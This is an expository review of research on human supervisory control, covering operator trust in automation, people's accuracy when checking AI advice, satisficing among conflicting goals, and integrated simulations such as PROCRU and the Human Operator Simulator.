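The signal detection calculations treat the automation's accuracy as fixed and known. In practice, operators judge that accuracy as they work, and faults can change their judgment. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes misuse, in which people rely on automation inappropriately, from disuse, in which they reject its capabilities.

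In *Trust, control strategies, and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992), Lee and Moray studied how trust changes while people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could use automatic or manual control, and the plant developed faults. The researchers used regression to identify what changed the operators' ratings of trust, and time series analysis to describe how those changes unfolded. In outline, the time series model has this form:

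trust now = *a* × trust on the last trial + *b*₁ × performance now + *b*₂ × performance on the last trial + *c*₁ × fault size now + *c*₂ × fault size on the last trial + random variation

The first term carries part of the previous trial's trust into the current one. If *a* is 0.5, half of any loss of trust remains one trial later and an eighth remains after three, as long as nothing else changes. An operator may therefore still distrust a controller that engineers have already repaired.

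Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, report Moray's explanation that the model goes back only one trial because adding earlier ones did not improve the fit. They nevertheless included earlier events in their own version for fighter pilots, and added a term for danger. They based these additions on their reading of the literature, and wanted to gather data from pilots through a demonstration in a simulated cockpit.

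Whether an operator uses automation also depends on how well they think they can do the job themselves. The doctoral thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with the pasteurisation plant. A time series model based on trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in operators' use of three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results.

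Those percentages are for the use of automation, not for trust. They overstate how much trust and self-confidence explain on their own, because the model also includes each operator's bias and the effect of previous use on current use. For example, the behavior of an operator who left a controller on automatic all day would be easy to predict without measuring trust.

### When reliance changes what the operator can learn

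An operator who switches off a controller may lose the chance to see that it has recovered. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, include this effect in their model. The model builds on decision field theory, in which a person's preference between two options drifts and fluctuates until it crosses a threshold.

The simulated operator has a belief, *B*, about how capable the automation is. When information about its true capability, *C*, is available, the belief moves towards it:

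new *B* = *B* + (*C* − *B*)/*b*₁

The constant *b*₁ is 1 for a perfectly clear display and larger for a poor one. Without information, the belief drifts back towards the operator's initial belief, *B*₀:

new *B* = *B* + (*B*₀ − *B*)/*b*₀

Trust follows this belief with some inertia:

new trust = (1 − *s*) × trust + *s* × *B* + random variation

The same equations give self-confidence from the operator's belief about their own manual control. Preference is trust minus self-confidence. The operator switches to automatic control when preference rises above a threshold *θ*, and to manual control when it falls below −*θ*.

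Suppose pump C's controller has failed and the operator has taken over by hand. Trust and belief are both at 0.2, self-confidence is steady at 0.6, and *θ* is 0.2, so the operator will return to automatic control when trust exceeds 0.8. An engineer then repairs the controller, raising its capability to 1. If the operator can see what the controller would be doing, with *b*₁ at 2 and *s* at 0.5, trust rises to 0.4, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.85, and the operator switches back at the fourth step. If the operator can see the controller's performance only while it is running, with *b*₀ at 50 and an initial belief of 1, the operator takes 70 steps to switch back. An operator whose initial belief was 0.7 would never switch back, except through random fluctuations.

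Gao and Lee think this difference may explain why operators in some studies resumed using repaired automation quickly, while in others their trust did not fully recover. A designer could shorten the delay by showing operators, while the automation is switched off, what it would do if it were on.

The researchers compared the model with an experiment in which 24 people ran a pasteurisation plant in four-minute trials over three days. Faults affected automatic control in some trials and manual control in others. Half of the conditions included a continuous sound linked to the state of the plant, and the others had unrelated noise. The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in the time operators spent on automatic control.

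Gao and Lee chose some of the constants by searching for a good fit, and they call for tests on a wider range of data. They also tried different values, and the results show that the model's fit to reliance is good evidence for reluctance to switch but weak evidence for inertia in trust. In the condition where the full model explained 79 per cent of the variance, it still explained 77 per cent without inertia (with *s* set to 1), but only 6 per cent without the threshold. The participants usually spent a whole trial in one mode, which only a model with a threshold can reproduce.

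The model also predicted ratings of trust, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.90. For self-confidence, the correlation was 0.47 in one condition, largely because one participant's confidence fell sharply when a fault began.

### People who check the work of AI

Researchers have begun to apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI systems. A person who accepts a correct answer from the AI scores a hit, and one who accepts a wrong answer raises a false alarm. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this idea to calculate the accuracy of someone who forms an opinion and then sees the AI's advice:

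accuracy = *hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *h*)*mH*

Here *h* and *m* are the accuracies of the human and the machine working alone. *H* is the chance that a person who was wrong accepts correct advice, and *F* is the chance that a person who was right accepts wrong advice. If *h* is 70 per cent, *m* is 80 per cent, *H* is 70 per cent and *F* is 30 per cent, the combined accuracy is 82.6 per cent.

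With the same sensitivity, accuracy can still vary with the criterion. If this person accepts advice more readily, so that *H* is 85 per cent and *F* is 49 per cent, accuracy rises to 83.5 per cent. If they are more sceptical, with *H* at 51 per cent and *F* at 15 per cent, it falls to 80.1 per cent. Accepting advice more readily helps here because the AI is more accurate than the person, but it can lower accuracy when the person is the better judge.

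Alternatively, the human and the AI can answer independently, and a second person can settle any disagreement. If that person is also right 70 per cent of the time, accuracy is again 82.6 per cent. This arrangement is therefore more accurate whenever people who see the advice are too poor at telling good advice from bad to reach that figure, although it takes a second person's time.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) provides data on how well people make that distinction. The AI was right on 46 of 122 low-confidence items and wrong on the other 76. Showing people the model's answers directly raised their accuracy well above the unaided level on the items the AI had right. It produced no meaningful gain on the items the AI had wrong, and people adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Accuracy on the items the AI had right was 25.1 percentage points higher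 with this form of assistance than with one based on subtasks (*p* < 0.001), but the two did not differ significantly on the items it had wrong (*p* = 0.307).

The assistance therefore gave people little protection against the AI's errors, although such protection is the main reason for having them check its work. But those results do not separate sensitivity from criterion. People might have been unable to recognise the errors (low sensitivity), or they might have accepted answers on too little evidence (a lax criterion). Better training or clearer evidence would help in the first case, while a change in incentives might be enough in the second.

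How the AI presents its help may also move the criterion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares systems that recommend an answer with systems that help people examine hypotheses. People using hypothesis-driven systems kept a threshold for accepting evidence similar to the one they used without AI. Two systems can thus produce the same accuracy but lead people to make different kinds of error, and which system is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

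An AI that reliably indicates when it might be wrong can be more useful than a more accurate one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows this with a signal detection model. For example, suppose a person is right 70 per cent of the time. Deferring to an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time but always equally confident can give them at most 80 per cent accuracy. A second AI is right 95 per cent of the time in the half of cases where it is confident and 55 per cent in the rest, which is 75 per cent overall. If the person follows this AI only when it is confident and remains 70 per cent accurate on the other cases, their accuracy is 82.5 per cent.

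### Trust as a state, or as a summary of behaviour

Researchers measure trust in two main ways. Lee and Moray asked operators to rate it. Douer and Meyer also infer it from behaviour, taking a wider gap between the cutoffs as a sign of greater trust. This behavioural measure cannot explain why people rely on automation, because it measures how much they rely on it.

Some evidence suggests that trust ratings capture a state that affects behaviour. Muir and Moray (1996) found that the more operators trusted automation, the more they used it and the less they monitored it. Lee's thesis also found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it, and that their individual biases in using it corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation. An attitude that predicts both use and monitoring is more informative than a record of either one.

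However, the correlations do not establish what causes what. Recent faults could lower an operator's trust rating and separately lead them to switch to manual control. An operator might also rely on a controller they distrust because they are too busy to do anything else, or switch off one they trust to practise. Operators with the same trust rating can also make different choices because their self-confidence differs.

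How trust develops is also uncertain. Muir and Moray concluded from an experiment that trust in a machine is based first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. In *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

In Gao and Lee's equations, trust is a running average of what the operator believes about the automation, plus random variation. It could be a real mental state or just a convenient summary of the operator's experience. An experimenter could test this by changing people's trust without changing the automation's performance, for instance by describing the same controller as either well tested or experimental. If trust ratings then predicted reliance among people who had seen the same faults and had the same workload, trust would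 help explain reliance beyond what their experience explains. If recent faults and previous use predicted reliance just as well, a designer could predict it without asking operators to rate their trust.

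## Settling for good enough when goals conflict

Someone has to choose the pressure a pump should hold, whether it runs automatically or by hand. No single setting gives the best service to the upper floors, the lowest energy use and the least wear on the seals. Operators of ships, aircraft and power stations face similar conflicts between speed, energy, wear and safety.

To find the best compromise, an engineer needs an objective function that combines all the goals into one score. Suppose a pressure of 4.8 bar scores 5 out of 10 for service and 8 for economy, while 5.2 bar scores 8 and 4. If the two goals count equally, 4.8 bar has the higher total, 13 to 12. If service counts one and a half times as much as economy, 5.2 bar has the higher total, 16 to 15.5. In the optimal control model the modeller supplies these weights, but people at the waterworks may never have decided how much service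 should count relative to economy.

Sheridan called talk of optimal control with real people and real processes "mostly nonsense", because a precise objective function hardly ever exists. Operators can say what is better or worse among situations they have thought about, but they have trouble judging combinations far from anything they want. The standard way to measure someone's preferences is to offer a series of choices between lotteries, such as a 70 per cent chance of one outcome and a 30 per cent chance of a second, or an even chance of a third and a fourth. Sheridan considered many of these methods theoretically rigorous but "empirical disasters".

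Charny and Sheridan (1986), in *Satisficing Decision-Making in Supervisory Control*, add that the measurement takes a long time when there are many goals, and that operators' preferences may change as they learn how the process behaves. Operators often do not know what they want until they see which outcomes are possible, and they also have to reconcile their own wishes with those of managers, colleagues and regulators.

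Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, proposed in the 1950s that people in this position satisfice. They use experience to form an aspiration level, which is how good a solution they can reasonably expect to find, and accept the first option that meets it. With several goals, the option has to meet the aspiration level for each one. An operator who wants at least 5 for service and 4 for economy would accept either of the two pressures above. Someone who tries low pressures first will settle on 4.8 bar and someone who starts high will settle on 5.2, so the choice depends on the search order as well as the goals.

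### Naming a point and seeing what is possible

In 1982 Andrzej Wierzbicki and colleagues devised a computer aid based on aspiration levels, which Sheridan adapted for supervisory control. The computer starts with equations for what the process can achieve but no information about what the operator wants. The operator names an aspiration point, says which changes would be improvements, and indicates roughly how important each goal is. The computer then returns the best achievable point relative to that aspiration. If the operator is not satisfied, they name another point.

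For example, let *x* be the score for service and *y* the score for economy, and suppose the pump can achieve any combination up to *x* + *y* = 10. The operator asks for (7, 6), which adds up to 13. A simple rule for the computer is to choose the achievable point that maximises

the smaller of *w*₁(*x* − 7) and *w*₂(*y* − 6)

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights. With equal weights, the rule divides the shortfall of 3 equally and returns (5.5, 4.5). The operator decides that this is too little service and asks for (8, 4). The shortfall is now 2, so the computer returns (7, 3). By comparing the two answers, the operator learns that 1.5 points of extra service cost 1.5 points of economy. If service had twice the weight of economy in the first request, its shortfall would be half as large, and the answer would be (6, 4).

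An aspiration below the limit also produces a result on the limit. If the operator asks for (4, 3), there are 3 points to spare, and the computer again returns (5.5, 4.5). A person following Simon's rule would stop at (4, 3), because it meets both aspirations. Wierzbicki's method leaves the satisficing to the operator, who decides when the computer's optimised answer is good enough.

A computer that maximised a weighted sum of the scores would be much less useful here. With a slight preference for service, it would choose (10, 0). Charny and Sheridan point out that no set of weights can select some reasonable compromises. Suppose the only options are (10, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 10). The middle one beats the first only if service has less than 45 per cent of the weight, and beats the last only if service has more than 55 per cent. An operator who asks for (7, 7) gets (5, 5) at once, because its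 largest shortfall is 2 and the others each have a largest shortfall of 6.

### A ship, a path and two volunteers

James Roseborough, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began to build a computer-graphics version of the method for a moving process. The operator had to bring a large ship to its final position while balancing four measures of performance:

- the time taken
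- the energy used
- the deviation from an ideal path that avoided obstacles
- the deviation from the ideal final position

The computer solved the ship's nonlinear equations to find these four quantities for each possible course. Sheridan wanted to study what helps people decide what they want, but his 1984 report describes the apparatus and gives no results. Later that year, *Getting Mental Models and Computer Models to Cooperate* (Sheridan, Roseborough and colleagues, 1984) still described experiments on exploring one's own objective function as ongoing. Roseborough's doctoral thesis, *Aiding human operators with state estimates* (1988), is closer in subject to the Kalman filter than to conflicting goals.

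Leonid Charny, another of Sheridan's students, studied how a person and a computer might plan together. The screen showed a grid with time along one side and possible responses along the other. The operator chose one response for each time step and could move only to an adjacent response at the next. The brightness of each square showed its semi-random reward, and the operator tried to collect the largest total.

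In informal trials, Charny first asked operators to find the best path by eye, which proved harder than expected. Next they picked a few points for the path to pass through, and the computer joined them by always taking the most rewarding next step. This did not work well either, because a step worth 5 may lead only to a step worth 1, while a step worth 3 leads to one worth 8. Results were much better when the computer joined the operators' points using dynamic programming, which takes later rewards into account to find the best path. The points also saved computing time by ruling out large parts of the grid.

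Charny checked some of the chosen points by having the computer skip every other one and find its own path around it. The computer could have found a better path this way, but so far it had not. Sheridan gives no scores or number of participants. The task tested how to divide a search between person and computer. It had only one goal, the total reward, so it did not test how people balance conflicting goals. Sheridan suggested adding a conflict by penalizing operators for the time they and the computer used.

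By 1986 Charny and Sheridan had a program called GraMAD for problems with several goals, and formal results from two participants. Each participant solved six problems with five goals apiece, such as planning a campaign tour to reach various groups of voters. Each problem had about a hundred options, and any option that was better than another in one respect was worse in a different one. The participants set weights and limits, asked the computer for its best option, and repeated this until they were satisfied. The computer recorded every weight, limit and answer, and the time between requests.

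Charny and Sheridan could not find a simple criterion for when participants would judge an option good enough. This is a serious gap for a theory of satisficing, which mainly predicts when people will stop searching. Real rewards did not help explain when participants stopped. Participants worked longer on problems that interested them than on those with prizes, and one chose an option with no gains or losses in a game with small prizes.

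The participants also replaced some of the goals with their own. In planning the campaign tour, one participant considered only television time and the combined number of Democrats and independents. In a problem about visiting holiday flats to collect coupons, the same participant looked at coupons per unit of time. A weighted sum of the five original goals cannot represent that ratio, so a designer who measured the participant's weights would have learned little about the choice.

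Some informal trials tested aspiration points without adjustable weights. Participants struggled to choose the next point after seeing the computer's answer, because they had no way to ask for a little more of one thing. One participant also found the computer's answers to unachievable requests of little value. The trials are a somewhat unfair test of Sheridan's method, which lets the operator state the rough importance of each goal. Choosing a new point is also much harder with five goals than with the two in the example.

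Both participants kept a feature turned on that showed how much they would have to change a weight or limit to get a different answer. They disliked comparing pairs of options, a standard way of measuring preferences, and usually lost interest after about twenty pairs. Neither found a full map of the choices useful, but their opinions of the three displays are less informative because they always used the map first, when they had the least practice.

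Charny continued the work in a doctoral thesis, *Adaptive goal-setting in tasks with multiple criteria* (Charny, 1989). The 1986 experiment is useful mainly as a source of ideas for designers. It had two participants and did not compare the program with unaided choice, so it cannot establish that the program led to better decisions.

### Benefit against cost

Goodrich, Stirling and Frost (1998), in *A Theory of Satisficing Decisions and Control*, define "good enough" without a fixed aspiration level. They give every option two separate ratings. The first, which they call accuracy, measures how well the option serves the main goal. The second, liability, measures its cost in resources, danger or other drawbacks. An option is satisficing if

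benefit ≥ *b* × cost

The constant *b* sets the margin, which is a ratio rather than a difference. The idea comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi's theory of inquiry, in which a person keeps every hypothesis whose support outweighs the value of rejecting it. The aim is to avoid serious errors, and several hypotheses may remain.

To make the two ratings comparable, Goodrich and colleagues scale each so that it adds up to 1 over all the options. Suppose the four pumps' operator considers five pressures, and that 5.0 bar is already enough for the upper floors:

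| Pressure (bar) | Share of benefit | Share of cost | Benefit/cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| 5.0 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 1.39 |
| 5.2 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| 5.4 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.78 |

With *b* at 1, the pressures of 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2 bar are all satisficing. Raising *b* to 1.2 leaves only 5.0, and raising it to 1.5 leaves none. At least one option always passes when *b* is 1 or less, because both columns add up to 1, so the benefit cannot be smaller than the cost in every row.

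The operator can shorten the list by dropping any option that another dominates, meaning that the other is better on either benefit or cost and no worse on the second. Here 5.0 bar dominates 5.2 because it has the same benefit at a lower cost. The remaining options, 4.8 and 5.0, are "strongly satisficing". If a machine must choose one option, it can take the one with the largest value of benefit − *b* × cost, which is 5.0 bar when *b* is 1.

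Because of the scaling, adding an option can make others pass even though nothing about them has changed. Suppose someone adds a sixth pressure, 5.8 bar, with the same benefit as 5.0 bar and a cost equal to that of the other five combined. The cost shares of the original five fall by half, but their benefit shares fall by only a fifth, so all five now pass with *b* at 1, including 4.6 and 5.4 bar. A designer who uses this version of the theory therefore has to choose the list of options with care.

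Goodrich and colleagues tested the 1998 theory on simulated machines, not on people. On a simple unstable system, a controller that planned only one step ahead performed about 4 per cent worse than the optimum. In another problem, a ship had to cross strong currents to reach an island as quickly as possible. The controller missed a favourable current when it planned one step ahead, but with two steps it used the current and came within about 17 per cent of the best time.

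### When a driver has to take over

*Satisficing Revisited* (Goodrich, Stirling and Boer, 1999) applies the same comparison to people, with skills as the options. Driving requires skills such as keeping a steady speed, following another car and braking. Under the paper's theory, a driver must change skills when the current one is no longer satisficing. If it is still satisficing but another would be better, changing is optional. This could explain why someone follows a slow car for miles on an almost empty road and then suddenly decides to overtake.

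A driving simulator experiment tested the compulsory kind of change with cruise control on. At random intervals another car cut in front, and the driver had to judge whether the automation could handle this or whether to brake. The driver was supervising an automatic controller, much like the pump operator.

The researchers estimated benefit and cost from the drivers' own behaviour. The benefit of not braking was the proportion of moments without braking at which the gap was closing faster, relative to its size, than at the current moment. The cost was the proportion of braking moments with a longer headway, which is the time the driver's car would take to cover the gap at its present speed. Neither figure depends on a list of options, so this version avoids the problem with the sixth pressure.

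For example, suppose the benefit of leaving the cruise control on is 0.2 and the cost is 0.6. With *b* at 0.20, the benefit exceeds 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and the driver need not brake. With *b* at 0.53, the benefit is below 0.32 and the driver should. The researchers chose these two values of *b* to fit the data, the first to minimise the total number of errors and the second to balance the different kinds:

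| Type of error | *b* = 0.20 | *b* = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule called for braking, driver did not brake | 1.95% | 8.37% |
| Driver braked, rule did not call for it | 8.09% | 4.88% |
| All errors | 10.04% | 13.25% |

Professional drivers then faced similar situations in real cars on a closed track. The rule made one error in fifty trials, when it called for braking and the driver did not brake. But the researchers had re-estimated the benefit, the cost and *b* for the track, so this is another good fit rather than a prediction from the simulator. The best-fitting *b* was 0.21. Goodrich and colleagues compare it with 0.53 in the simulator, but the same method gave 0.20 there, so the agreement is closer than they suggest. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the cost curve had not also changed.

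The rule separates braking from not braking quite well, but this does not establish that drivers weigh benefits against drawbacks. Its two curves summarise when the drivers braked, so some agreement with their behaviour is inevitable. The researchers also did not compare it with a simpler rule, such as braking whenever the time to collision falls below a fixed limit.

### Is satisficing just optimising with search costs?

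Critics of Simon's idea can argue that a satisficer is an optimiser who counts the cost of looking. Suppose each new pump setting the operator tries is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100, and each trial costs $2 in time and effort. If the best setting so far is worth *a* dollars, one more trial will improve on it by an average of

(100 − *a*)²/200

This equals the $2 cost when *a* is 80. The optimal policy is therefore to accept the first setting worth at least $80, which is what a satisficer with an aspiration level of $80 would do. In their 1998 paper, Goodrich and colleagues describe a satisficing search as one that ends when further searching would cost more than its expected benefit.

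In *Satisficing Revisited*, Goodrich and colleagues reply that adding search costs changes the problem and leaves out how the person chose the new objective. To calculate the $80, the operator must know the range of possible values, their probabilities and the price of a trial. Someone who lacks a precise objective function for the pump is unlikely to know all of these. Working them out also takes effort, so a strict optimiser would have to decide how much effort to spend on that, then how much to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Simon's operator needs only some experience of what is usually possible.

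This reply is convincing about what a person has to calculate, but it does not make satisficing independent of optimisation. Goodrich and colleagues derive their own rule by maximising a weighted total of the payoffs from accepting and rejecting options. If benefit has weight *α* and cost has weight 1 − *α*, the best rule is to accept an option when its benefit is at least *b* times its cost, where *b* = (1 − *α*)/*α*. A *b* of 0.20 therefore gives benefit five times the weight of cost. They also prove, for two kinds of control problem, that a satisficing controller makes the same choices as an optimal one if it plans all the way to the end and takes the option with the largest margin.

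The two accounts make different predictions when circumstances change. If the price of a trial rises from $2 to $8, an optimiser should immediately lower the standard from $80 to $60. An operator whose aspiration comes from past results would keep to $80 at first and lower it only after some disappointing searches. An experimenter could tell the accounts apart by changing the price without warning and recording which settings people accept.

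Optimisation predicts an operator's everyday choices more precisely because it gives a single best setting, but only if the researcher can measure the objective function beforehand. Satisficing requires less information but predicts less. With *b* at 1, one operator could run the pump at 4.8 bar and another at 5.0, and both would fit the theory. Goodrich and colleagues see this as an advantage, because some of the variation in human behaviour may come from having several acceptable options rather than from error. However, a researcher has to fix *b* before seeing the choices, as with the goals in a normative model. Even then, the theory predicts when a driver must take over from the cruise control, but not when the driver behind a slow car will overtake.

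## Joining the parts: simulations of a whole operator

An integrated model combines several narrower models, such as those of scanning and failure detection, so that time the simulated operator spends on one task is unavailable for the others. *Quantitative Modeling of Human Performance in Complex, Dynamic Systems* (eds. Baron, Kruser and Huey, 1990) is the US National Research Council's review of such models.

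### Four routes to an integrated model

The review's chapter *Approaches to Human Performance Modeling* distinguishes four routes, which differ in what the modeller starts from.

The information processing approach starts from psychology. The modeller breaks each job into small actions, such as moving the eyes or reaching for a knob, and adds up their times. The control theory approach starts from equations for the process and usually extends the optimal control model by adding procedures and decisions to the simulated person's steering.

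In the task network approach, the modeller draws a chart of the tasks and gives each one a time and a chance of error. Suppose the operator takes 5 seconds to acknowledge an alarm at pump B and 3 seconds to read the gauge. In 70 per cent of cases the operator then restarts the pump, which takes 20 seconds. In the rest, the operator shuts it down and starts a spare, which takes 90 seconds. The average time is 8 + 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 90 = 49 seconds. The queueing models of Chu and Rouse belong to this family.

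The knowledge-based route comes from artificial intelligence. The modeller writes an expert's knowledge as rules, such as "if the pressure is normal and the motor speed is high, suspect a leak". A program compares the rules with a list of facts about the current problem, applies one that matches, adds the result to the list and repeats.

| Route | What it makes easy | What it makes hard |
|---|---|---|
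| Information processing | Comparing panel layouts and estimating times for new tasks | Representing the operator's understanding of a fast-changing process |
| Control theory | Representing uncertainty about a moving process | Representing operators who have wide discretion in how they work |
| Task network | Describing work at any level of detail, in a form managers can follow | Representing tasks that overlap or affect each other |
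| Knowledge-based | Representing diagnosis and other choices between courses of action | Testing the model against data |

The last difficulty is partly a lack of standards for testing knowledge-based models. According to the chapter, their supporters argued convincingly that the usual statistical tests did not suit these models, but never specified which tests would.

### PROCRU: a crew on approach

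The chapter's main example of the control theory route is PROCRU, the Procedure-Oriented Crew Model. Sheldon Baron and three colleagues at Bolt Beranek and Newman presented it in 1980 at NASA's *Sixteenth Annual Conference on Manual Control*. It simulates an airliner crew from approach to landing, to help designers see how changes in procedures, equipment or the division of work affect performance and safety. One simulated pilot flies the aircraft while another monitors and assists. Both are full models, with different duties and priorities. The third crew member, the second officer, is a simple program that responds to events and makes requests.

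Each simulated pilot repeats four steps:

1. **Estimate the situation.** A Kalman filter works from imperfect instrument readings, as in the optimal control model. Spoken messages wait in memory until the pilot attends to them.
2. **Find which procedures are enabled.** Every procedure has a condition for starting, such as passing a certain altitude. The pilot judges this from the estimate, so a wrong estimate can start a procedure too early or too late.
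3. **Compute the expected gain of each.** The gain depends on the priorities of the flight and on the estimated situation.
4. **Carry out the best.** The pilot performs the procedure with the largest gain. It may be a checklist with fixed steps or a continuous activity such as steering.

Suppose the pilot who is flying has drifted below the approach path just as the other pilot calls out an altitude. The flying pilot knows that a message has arrived but must attend to it to learn its content. In this invented example, the gain from correcting the path is 100 points times the chance that the aircraft is more than one dot low on the instrument's scale. The gain from attending to the callout starts at 20 points and rises by 5 for every second the pilot delays.

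The filter estimates that the aircraft is 0.9 dots low, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The chance that it is more than one dot low is 31 per cent, so correcting the path is worth 31 points and the pilot does that first. Four seconds later, the estimate has fallen to 0.5 dots. Further correction is now worth less than 1 point, while the value of attending to the callout has risen to 40. The pilot attends to the callout and learns that the aircraft has passed 1,000 feet, which enables the next checklist. The checklist therefore starts several seconds late, although nobody has forgotten it or misheard the callout.

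While attending to the callout, the pilot learns nothing new from the flight instruments, so the uncertainty about the path grows. If the standard deviation reaches 0.3 dots, the chance of being more than one dot low rises from 0.6 per cent to about 5 per cent. Uncertainty can also change which job comes first. If the estimate is 0.8 dots low with a standard deviation of 0.2, correcting the path is worth only 16 points and the new callout comes first. If the standard deviation is 0.4 after a longer time away from the instruments, correcting the path is worth 31 points and comes before the callout.

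PROCRU generates its timeline of the crew's actions as the simulated flight progresses. An analyst can change a procedure or add a disturbance and see which tasks the crew does late as a result. When only one task is active, the simulation reduces to a model of that task, which researchers may already have tested. But the order in which the crew does tasks depends on priorities that the analyst has to supply.

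In *Multi-crew Model Analytic Assessment of Landing Performance and Decision-making Demands*, Milgram, Vanderwijngaart and colleagues (1984) ran PROCRU on two realistic flight scenarios. They also compared a normal final approach with an accelerated one, and suggested that the expected gains could measure decision-making load. If several procedures had high gains at once, the pilot would have to postpone something important.

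The closest test of the whole model came from the National Aerospace Laboratory in the Netherlands. Visser (1987), in *PROCRU simulation results compared with Metro II in-flight ILS approach data*, compared the model's output with real approaches by a research aircraft. The model predicted event times and flight paths with acceptable accuracy, though Visser also found weaknesses in its computer implementation. The flights were an addition to another project and were not designed to test PROCRU. The order of events on a standard approach also depends heavily on the written procedures and the aircraft's speed, so even a model that poorly describes how pilots choose between tasks might predict most of the timeline correctly.

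### The Human Operator Simulator

PROCRU takes the time for each fixed procedure as an input. The Human Operator Simulator (HOS), the chapter's example of the information processing route, calculates that time from the times of smaller actions. Its developers reasoned that thousands of jobs involve the same few actions, such as looking at a display, taking in a reading, recalling a number and moving a hand. They based the times for these actions on hundreds of published studies and their own experiments. The analyst describes the equipment and the operator's procedures in an English-like language, and the program works out which actions the simulated operator needs.

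Suppose an operator has to reset the pressure at pump B. Moving the eyes to the gauge takes 0.1 seconds and reading it takes 0.2. The operator has a 20 per cent chance of forgetting the target pressure and having to look it up, which takes 1 second. Reaching for the knob takes 0.4 seconds and turning it takes 1.5. The average total is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 + 1.5 = 2.4 seconds. If a new panel puts the knob further away and the reach takes 0.8 seconds, the total rises to 2.8. A designer can compare the two panels without timing anyone, provided that the actions happen one after another, so that their times add up.

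The simulated operator works on one procedure at a time but can switch between them quickly. The choice of procedure depends on how critical the analyst rated each one and how long it has waited. For monitoring and adjusting, the choice also depends on how close the reading is to its desired value.

Glenn and Doane (1981), in *A Human Operator Simulator Model of the NASA Terminal Configured Vehicle (TCV)*, compared HOS with the recorded eye movements of pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had two main electronic displays, one for the aircraft's attitude and flight path and one with a map. On some approaches, they chose the path and an autopilot held it between their commands. On others, the autopilot flew the early part of a curved approach by itself. These are the shares of time spent looking at each display in two parts of the approach:

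| Part of the approach | Attitude display, pilots | HOS | Map, pilots | HOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base leg, straight approach | 79% | 67% | 3% | 8% |
| Base leg, curved, pilot choosing the path | 47% | 62% | 42% | 11% |
| Base leg, curved, autopilot alone | 38% | 61% | 39% | 12% |
| Final approach, straight | 94% | 92% | 0% | 2% |

The simulation reproduced one of the three trends Glenn and Doane identified in the pilots' data, the shift towards the attitude display near the runway. It failed to reproduce the much greater use of the map on curved approaches. The simulated pilot used the map to judge a turn, but then converted the error into a bank angle and watched the attitude display while adjusting the bank. Real pilots apparently relied more on the map throughout the turn. HOS also failed to reproduce the pilots' reduced use of the attitude display when the autopilot flew alone.

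*Applications*, another chapter of the 1990 review, calls the agreement high and reports a correlation of 0.91. Pooling the figures for both displays gives about that value, but largely because the real and simulated pilots both looked at the attitude display far more than at the map. For the attitude display alone, the correlation across the 15 combinations of flight segment and approach is only 0.65. HOS therefore predicted which display would get more attention better than it predicted how that attention would vary across segments and approaches.

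The simulated pilot lost effective control near the height at which a pilot must decide whether to land. Far from the runway, the instrument errors changed slowly enough for the simulated pilot to make a correction, watch the error shrink and then stop. Close to the runway, they changed so quickly that it kept overshooting, which swung the errors from one extreme to the other, and it neglected everything else needed for the landing. Glenn and Doane attributed this to their limited understanding of how pilots steer, and suggested that the simulated pilot make brief, preplanned corrections near the runway. They called the agreement with the eye-movement data "somewhat incidental" and concluded that HOS was a suitable tool for describing pilots' work.

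Other studies tested HOS on simpler tasks. According to *Approaches to Human Performance Modeling*, the component models of HOS reproduced the data its developers had derived them from, and simulations of some other controlled experiments were accurate enough to justify moving on to complex systems. However, HOS had seldom been compared numerically with real operators of complex systems, and no one knew how well it would perform if the times of small actions did not simply add up.

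### Automation that fails, and drivers who look away

Later modellers dealt more directly with automation. In *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction* (2017), Sebok and Wickens built three tools around the idea that more automation improves performance in routine work but worsens it when the automation fails. They applied the tools to an aircraft's flight management system, a robotic arm and the control of an environmental process.

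The first tool ranked three designs for the flight management system in the same order as experts did. Sebok and Wickens compared the second tool's predictions of operators' complacency with performance in the same conditions. They compared the third tool's predictions with measured times to detect and repair faults under four kinds of automation. Agreement with experts is the weakest of these tests, because the experts may share the modellers' assumptions. Measured repair times are better evidence of what operators do after a failure.

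*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala, 2025) models a driver who is searching for something on a touchscreen. Here "supervisory" also describes a process inside the driver's head. One part of the model drives the car, another searches the screen, and a third, the supervisor, selects which of them can use the eyes.

All three parts learn by trial and error in a simulation. The driving part loses a point for every tenth of a second off the road, and more for driving too fast or too slowly. The search part loses points as time passes and gains some for finishing. Each of these two parts learns to estimate its value, which is the total reward it can expect from now on, with later rewards counting for less. The supervisor receives only these two estimates and which task the driver is looking at. It learns to move the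 eyes to earn the highest combined reward, with driving counting five times as much as searching.

While the driver looks at the screen, an internal model predicts where the car is. The prediction becomes less certain over time, so the value of the driving task falls. In training, the researchers repeatedly blocked the driving part's vision for 0.2 to 5 seconds, so it learned that greater uncertainty leads to losses. Each eye movement between the road and the screen also takes 0.2 seconds, during which the driver cannot see the road.

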